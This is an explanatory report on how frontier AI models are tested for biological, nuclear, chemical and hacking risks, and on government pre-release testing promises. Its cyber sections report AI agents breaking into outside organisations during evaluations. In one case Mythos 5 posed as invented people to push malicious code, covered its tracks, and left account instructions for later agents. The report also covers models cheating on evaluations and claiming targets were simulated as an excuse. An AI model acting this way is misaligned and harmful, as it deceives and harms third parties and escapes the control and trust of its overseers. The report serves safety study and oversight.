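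The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the study a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%.

This trial is evidence against a very large effect, but people claim too much when they cite it as evidence that models do not help novices. If models had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the model group would have finished instead of four.

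### Why gains on paper shrink in the laboratory

The trials by Zhang and by Hong used many of the same models, so better models cannot explain why one found a large gain and the other did not.

Part of the explanation is that help with one step is harder to detect in a trial of the whole project. Suppose a project has three steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If a model doubles the chance of success at one step to 80%, a trial of that step alone would compare 40% with 80%, and 75 people per group would be plenty to detect the difference. A trial of the whole project with the same number of people would compare 6.4% with 12.8% and would probably show no significant effect, even though the model helps just as much.

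The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from Active Site's trial. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Lack of manual skill had looked like the main problem because only 12 of the 56 succeeded.

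Counting only the people who started correctly, 41% succeeded, rather than 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, many participants failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where a better model could help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift.

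An expert might have noticed the bad advice. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or whether an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

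Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. UK AISI says that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Motivation could explain that result, since keen participants may both ask the model more questions and work harder.

Lack of hands-on skill may matter less than many people assumed. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which surprised the researchers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) argues that people confuse basic techniques with the ability to diagnose an undocumented failure. According to the paper, a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose such failures takes years. The results for growing cells fit this argument. The low completion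 rate for the three core tasks shows that learning each technique is not enough.

### Results about last year's models

A four-person team worked on Active Site's trial for over a year. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. SecureBio had less than three weeks to assess GPT-6.2 Astra, too little time for an eight-week trial even if participants had already been recruited.

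The METR essay proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from any release, to check what the results of faster tests mean. Finding people who can run such a trial well is harder than paying for it. One such trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Trials of whether models help teams of experts design new weapons would be harder still to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and no established protocol to score them against.

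An outdated trial can still be useful. Researchers had disagreed about how many novices would succeed without AI, and this trial gave them a figure to compare later results with. The results also led some forecasters to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. That gives developers some idea in advance of what a worrying result would look like.

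The transcripts may stay useful longer than anything else the trial produced. They record what real novices asked, including the vague and badly worded questions that benchmark writers leave out. Testers can put the same questions to a new model in an afternoon and check whether it repeats the earlier model's mistakes. This doesn't show whether a novice would follow any better advice the new model gives, so testers would still need to run occasional new trials.

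Laboratory trials may overestimate or underestimate the real danger. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could spend much longer learning to use the models well.

A developer that runs trials after release must also be able to act on a bad result. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards later, provided it has already built them, which can take months. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, so it would need the results before release.

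## How are nuclear and chemical weapons risks tested?

Laboratory trials of novices work because a harmless virus can stand in for a dangerous one and any competent virologist can judge the results. Neither condition holds for nuclear weapons, where much of the detailed knowledge is secret and an attacker also needs nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. Chemical weapons are closer to biological ones in both respects, but developers publish few tests for them.

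### Exams without an answer key

A tester has to know the right answer to a question to score a model's response. The 57 virologists behind the Virology Capabilities Test could write down their answers and give them to AI companies. But the answer to a realistic question about weapon design may be classified, so a company without clearance may have no right to hold it. The company can still ask its model the question, but it can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. An official with clearance could, but telling the company that an answer is correct would disclose the secret.

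The Frontier Model Forum discussed the problem with nuclear security experts at workshops in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities, a developer struggles to work out how harm could happen, design a test for it or choose a threshold.

It also finds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, rather than dangerous knowledge. In biology and chemistry, testers can identify knowledge that is hazardous in itself. This is harder in the nuclear field, where so much depends on getting past the guards, fences and computer security around the material. An attacker also can't grow more plutonium from a small sample, as they could with a virus.

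The Forum therefore chose to ask whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant, which people can study without weapon secrets. The experts thought a model might help in theory by piecing together public information about a site, planning an attack on its layered defences, or deceiving its staff. Civilian operators have long been open about safety and operations. This openness was less risky when people had to request documents and compare them by hand, which a model can now do quickly.

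Hacking and manipulation skills would be just as useful against other critical infrastructure, so general tests of them already measure part of the danger. These tests cannot show whether a model could help someone defeat a particular plant's security, because the details are often secret.

### The government tests Claude

The US government has the classified knowledge and cleared staff needed to test for nuclear weapons risks. In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot due to run until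 February 2025. It then continued testing newer Claude models in its secure cloud, an Anthropic executive told WIRED in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

Testing a model where the secret information is kept lets people who know the correct answers grade its responses without sending those answers elsewhere. But the public learns almost nothing from this testing. Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, so outsiders can't compare two Claude models on nuclear weapons as they can on virology.

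After a year of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA looked for information that the agency could safely share. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

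Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations when checking the classifier, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures reveal the makeup of the test:

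share of harmful prompts = (100% − 96.2%) ÷ (100% − 94.8%) ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still classify all 80 correctly about one time in twenty. Even a small error rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations and raise 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be harmful.

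The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. Anthropic identified these as false alarms with a second tool, which provides more context by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts, because the red-teamers did not know the classifier was running and so did not write their prompts with it in mind. But Anthropic has not said how many of these prompts it caught or missed.

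The artificial prompts and the classifier both came from NNSA material. A high score therefore suggests that Anthropic followed the agency's guidance faithfully, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a carefully disguised request. The score also does not measure Claude's own knowledge.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But by March 2026, its partnership with the NNSA was in doubt. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that, according to the NNSA, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Because only the government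 can run this kind of test, an unrelated dispute with a developer can end the testing.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, that allow classified testing. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that anyone has tested these companies' models for nuclear knowledge.

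### What the companies' frameworks say

In spring 2025, Anthropic's policy still had capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic shortened "CBRN" to "CB". It said that knowledge can greatly speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons, whereas access to materials is a bigger obstacle to developing radiological and nuclear ones. It said the narrower focus was "for the time being" and that it was working closely with the Energy Department on nuclear risk.

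The weapons thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. The policy's threshold for automated research mentions weapons development as a field where rapid progress could threaten international security. But Anthropic's tests for that threshold cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

OpenAI's secondary list, its "research categories", includes a nuclear and radiological entry. It covers a model's ability to help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or get access to a nuclear one much faster, without detection. If a model had this ability, OpenAI suggests strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking into account the complexity of handling classified information.

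OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria for tracking a risk the nuclear category fails. The most likely one is the requirement that OpenAI be able to measure the ability, since it says some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an updated GPT-5.6, gives verdicts on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not on nuclear weapons.

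So neither company has specified a level of nuclear ability at which it must add protections. A new model could explain weapon physics much better than the last one without changing any of the published verdicts. Anthropic's usage policy would still ban requests for such explanations, and its nuclear classifier might also apply.

### Scarce material and secret knowledge

There is a good case that models add little nuclear risk. WIRED's article describes making a nuclear weapon as "a solved problem", since the original science is about 80 years old. A terrorist group without suitable material gains almost nothing from a better explanation of how to use it. The experts at the Forum's workshops broadly supported this view, and their field has decades of experience in keeping people away from the material.

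The argument is weaker for a government that already has reactors or enrichment plants, because it may have nuclear material but lack experienced designers. OpenAI's definition seems to allow for this, since it includes speeding up an undetected nuclear program. The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Radioactive sources are easier to get than plutonium because hospitals and factories use them. However, a radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb.

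Material is also hard to obtain partly because operators restrict details of site layouts, transport schedules and security systems to make theft harder to plan. If a model can infer some of those details from public documents, it makes material easier to obtain, and so weakens the barrier that is supposed to make its knowledge of weapons harmless.

Others say that only officials with clearance can judge the risk, which is true for weapon design but not for all testing. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this work. On weapon design, an uncleared tester could mistake a model's confident error for a dangerous secret, or the reverse. But much of the Forum's agenda requires no weapon secrets, and the Forum plans to develop tests that avoid classified information. Outsiders can also check whether a model refuses a worrying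 request without knowing the right answer to it.

When testing relies on cleared officials, nobody else can check their conclusions. The Forum explains on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it publishes nuclear-related material only after experts have reviewed it, in case it helps or inspires an attacker. This precaution is sensible for information about weapons, but the NNSA could follow it and still announce which models it had tested, when, and whether any had concerned it enough to ask for changes.

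The two views are compatible. Scarce material limits how much harm a model's advice could do, and officials are the best judges of how good that advice is. The scarcity is a sound reason to spend more effort on biology than on nuclear weapons. It doesn't justify leaving nuclear weapons out of the published assessments, because the public would then have no way to notice if the balance of risk changed.

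### Chemical weapons

Secrecy is a weaker reason for limited testing of chemical weapons risks than of nuclear ones, because testers can identify hazardous chemical knowledge much as they do in biology. Developers group chemical and biological risks together because knowledge and laboratory skill are major obstacles in both fields, but they mostly test biology.

Anthropic prioritizes biology because of the scale of the possible harm. A pathogen can spread by itself, while someone using chemicals would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to notice. This ranking is reasonable, but a single chemical attack could kill far fewer people than a pandemic and still meet California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths.

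The February Risk Report includes a table of results on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every entry is about biology. The table lists a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, interviews by biosecurity experts, long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a set of questions about laboratory protocols, DNA and cloning. The outside firms involved were SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science.

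Anthropic's search for jailbreaks also focuses on biology. The company pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but they must demonstrate it on eight biology questions, so the search would miss a method that worked only on chemistry. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the newest automated test for the novel weapons threshold was an RNA design task from May 2026.

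OpenAI says it prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the results as indicators for chemistry as well. For its High threshold, it runs four tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting, because it thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol passed the warning level on three of them, so OpenAI treated the model as High in both biology and chemistry. The tests for Critical involve designing or assessing proteins and DNA.

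Troubleshooting a failed experiment may require similar thinking in biology and chemistry, but protein design has much less to do with making a toxic chemical. This difference hardly matters for the strongest models at the lower threshold, because their biology results are high enough to trigger the stronger safeguards for chemistry too. It matters more for smaller and older models. In February, Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under its lighter protections partly because of its lower biology scores, which cannot show that the model was equally weak in chemistry.

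Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Both summaries give a joint verdict on chemical and biological weapons, so a reader cannot tell whether the uncertainty applies to both.

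One of the few published findings specific to chemical weapons is about safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes assisted with chemical weapons development in its tests, NDTV reported. Both that model and its predecessor were easier to misuse when operating a computer through its graphical interface. The finding does not show that the help would have been useful to an attacker, but a developer that tested refusals only in ordinary chat could have missed the problem.

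## How is hacking ability tested, and how can the testing itself cause harm?

Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to measure because a tester can let a model attack a real computer program, on a machine the tester owns, without hurting anyone. Biology testers can't let anyone grow a dangerous virus, and nuclear testers often don't have the correct answers because they are secret. But hacking tests can still cause harm, since testers are running a model capable of hacking, often with its safeguards off. In 2026, several models attacked people and companies outside the test.

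### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023, starting with questions in a chat and building harder tests as models improved. One common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of data, the flag, hidden behind a security flaw. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to combine many steps, as an intruder in a company's systems would. Testers also ask models to search real software for zero-days, flaws that its makers don't yet know about, and to write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw.

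Failing a capture-the-flag challenge counts against a model because the designer knows that a solution exists. A failure to find vulnerabilities in real software is harder to interpret, since the software may not have any.

In May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of UK AISI's ranges, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely (three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%), but a single success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

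UK AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. That revision raises the growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though two models aren't enough to establish a new one.

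### Why the answers are clearer than in biology

A model can do the whole job of hacking itself, whereas in biology testers have to guess how far good advice would get a person in a laboratory. Scoring is also simpler, because a computer can check whether the model retrieved the flag or whether an exploit works. Testers can give every model an identical copy of a network and repeat the attempt as often as they can afford. By comparison, Active Site needed 153 people and eight weeks for one biology trial.

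Success on a hacking test is strong evidence that a model can hack at least that well. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* uses hacking as an example of a test that can establish this kind of lower bound, but cautions that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one context carries over to another. For example, a simulated network may lack the many security staff who might be watching a real company's network.

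Failures remain ambiguous, because a model with a larger token budget might have succeeded.

Even a success can mislead if the model took a shortcut. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag by a route the designer did not intend may lack the skill the challenge was meant to measure. But a real attacker would take the shortcut too, so a model that cheats may still be dangerous.

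### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. The program was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

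Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, noting that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a large jump in the ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend and well beyond GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Project Glasswing had produced a surge of reported flaws, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and the evidence did not show how much of the surge was due to a better model.

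The finding about exploits is enough to justify caution. Many organisations are slow to install security updates, so a model that quickly turns a known flaw into a working attack is dangerous even if it never discovers a new one. But restricting one company's model only delays others' access to similar capabilities. UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have only months before anyone can download a similar model.

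On June 9, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic's general-release model, Fable 5, came with cyber safeguards.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and assessments by experts. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

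OpenAI's framework called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and continued some training and testing that did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown. The partial pause is compatible with the wording of the rule, but OpenAI decides when its safeguards are adequate.

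OpenAI had earlier said only that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra. By September 1, it had enough evidence to be definite, and *Path to Astra* (2026) designates Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had planted. In separate expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

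The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the published examples cover a few kinds of software, so the designation is partly an extrapolation. If the designation is wrong, it is too cautious.

OpenAI then had to show that it could release the model safely. It considered both malicious users and the possibility that the model would take unauthorised action by itself. Against malicious users, it relied on training, classifiers and limited access. In a test with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try again, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore needs its other safeguards, including account monitoring, to catch people who keep trying.

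Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would initially have access for advanced security work, and that more defenders would get it later. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

To assess the danger of unauthorised action, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and let them find tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

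Four weeks later, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. But OpenAI had modelled its test on an incident it was trying not to repeat, and the UK AISI result gives good reason to doubt the broader claim about alignment.

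### Agents that left the test

The incident behind OpenAI's test was the break-in at Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

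In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that that review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four incidents happened during cyber evaluations built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

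UK AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

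In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. In several cases, though, the institute thought that only the vigilance of individual people had prevented a worse outcome.

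| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in 2026 | July 21 | July 30; fourth incident on September 9 | August 4 |
| Internet access | Models escaped an isolated environment | Connected by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| What happened | Break-in at Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code |
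| Discovery | A week after the break-in | Review of old transcripts | Security alert three days after the behaviour began |

All of these incidents happened during evaluations in which the models ran without some or all of the safeguards used in the public versions. They are therefore weak evidence about how often the public versions would do the same.

The rates are hard to interpret even for test conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Fewer than nine agents may therefore have begun taking unsanctioned action without encouragement.

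### Did the models know?

UK AISI's agents were trying to solve their assigned task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. The institute had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. These circumstances explain some of the behaviour but not all of it, since agents also broke out of the task's limits in some runs with correct instructions.

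A model might attack real targets during a test because it sincerely but wrongly believes they are simulated, in which case better information might correct the mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

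The belief therefore looks more like an excuse than a mistake, at least some of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model had noticed that it was a simulation, though testers are often tempted to dismiss it in that case. Anthropic's incidents are somewhat easier to excuse, because the testers had told Claude that there was no internet connection.

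### What the testers changed

UK AISI isolated the machines within an hour of its alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most evaluation work could resume. By then the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs evaluations. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber ranges.

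A drawback of the pause was that it covered the weeks when OpenAI decided that Astra, its first Critical model, was safe enough to release. Tighter controls may also make tests less realistic, because a real attacker could use the whole internet. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling access more finely.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and did not restart its largest run until August 28. Its monitors had not covered every test in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all such tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, an expense smaller evaluators may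 struggle to afford.

Governments have responded too. The Trump administration finalised voluntary hacking tests for leading American models on August 3, days after the first disclosures, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). In November, Australia's cybersecurity authorities published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards and advises them to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The summer's evidence supports the warning. Anthropic's partner had relied on a description of the environment that turned out to be false, and UK AISI had relied on the models' training to keep them within the task.

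### Would these tests have found the cryptographic weaknesses?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

The usual cyber tests would probably not have revealed this ability. Capture-the-flag challenges often include cryptographic puzzles, but the designer has planted the flaw. A model could solve all of them without being able to discover anything new about a cipher that experts believe is sound. Searches of real software are a closer test because nobody knows the answer in advance. But they mostly target programming mistakes, and a weakness in the underlying mathematics can affect even correctly written programs.

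A direct test would give the model an open research problem and a large budget. Failure would be little evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the problem might have no solution. Success might be hard to recognise, since a theoretical advance can matter long before anyone turns it into a working attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold could also miss such an advance. It refers to working exploits and complete attacks, and a model could find a theoretical weakness in a widely used cipher without producing either.

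Such a test could also cause harm if the model succeeds. When Astra found two unknown flaws in a browser component, OpenAI could report them to the component's maintainers, who could then fix them. But a broken cryptographic standard would take years to replace, because so many devices and organisations depend on it. Until they had all switched, the tester would have to keep the attack secret, and anyone who stole it could use it without the model.

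## Which public bodies were expected to test models before release?

UK AISI's pause of its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August 2026 did not require any company to hold back a model. The institute has never had the power to approve or block a release, and it gets early access to a model only if the company agrees. This arrangement grew out of promises that companies and governments made in 2023 and 2024. Politicians told the public at the time that governments would test the most capable models before anyone could use them, but the companies' written commitments were usually weaker.

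### What the companies promised

A company can promise to test its model, or to have outside experts test it, without promising to let a government test it, so the table separates these two kinds of promise.

| Date | Document | Testing | Government access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Companies will arrange internal and external security tests before release | Not mentioned |
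| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Companies must submit their safety tests to the US government | Not required |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing statement | Governments and companies will collaborate on testing the next generation of models | Tests should happen before and after release, but no company explicitly promises access |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies will assess risks before release and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | A company's home government is one possible evaluator |
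| August 2024 | US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Joint research on evaluating models | The US institute will receive major new models before and after release |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. They promised internal and external red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, in areas including biology and cybersecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September. Independent experts would do part of the testing, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The wording did not require these experts to come from a government. CNAS (2023), a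 Washington think tank, noted that where the July commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded any model that only matched the best existing one.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the only document in the table with legal force, on October 30, 2023. According to CIO Dive, its reporting duty required companies to submit their safety tests to the government. Officials would see the companies' own results, but the duty did not let them test the models themselves. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

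### Several accounts of one agreement

Three days after Biden signed the order, Rishi Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" at Bletchley Park in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said governments and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. The UK government went further in its summary of the summit, writing that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing".

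The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it, ten countries, the EU and the companies agree that collaborating on tests is important and that testing should happen before and after deployment, but no company undertakes to hand over a model. Each government also accepts a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries". Taken literally, this gave the United States the main responsibility for most frontier models. Britain kept some claim to test them, because the text does not change governments' duty to protect their citizens wherever a model is used.

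The following week, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs a firmer account, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing their next models. When an MP asked whether the developers had promised full access, Clifford replied that the statement committed them to access consistent with such testing, but the published statement contains no such sentence. He also stressed that the agreement was not binding: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

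Britain was negotiating separate access agreements with three leading companies at the time. Clifford told the committee that the companies would not use the testers' questions in any future version of a model. Britain was not asking for model weights. It wanted at least the form of access the public would have, so it would test a chatbot through a chat window and an open-weight model in full. That minimum now looks like too little, since SecureBio needed a variant without classifiers to find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

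### "Home governments" at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, in extreme cases, not to release it if they could not keep those risks within limits they had set in advance. The wording on outside testing is loose. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent testers, their home governments or other bodies those governments choose.

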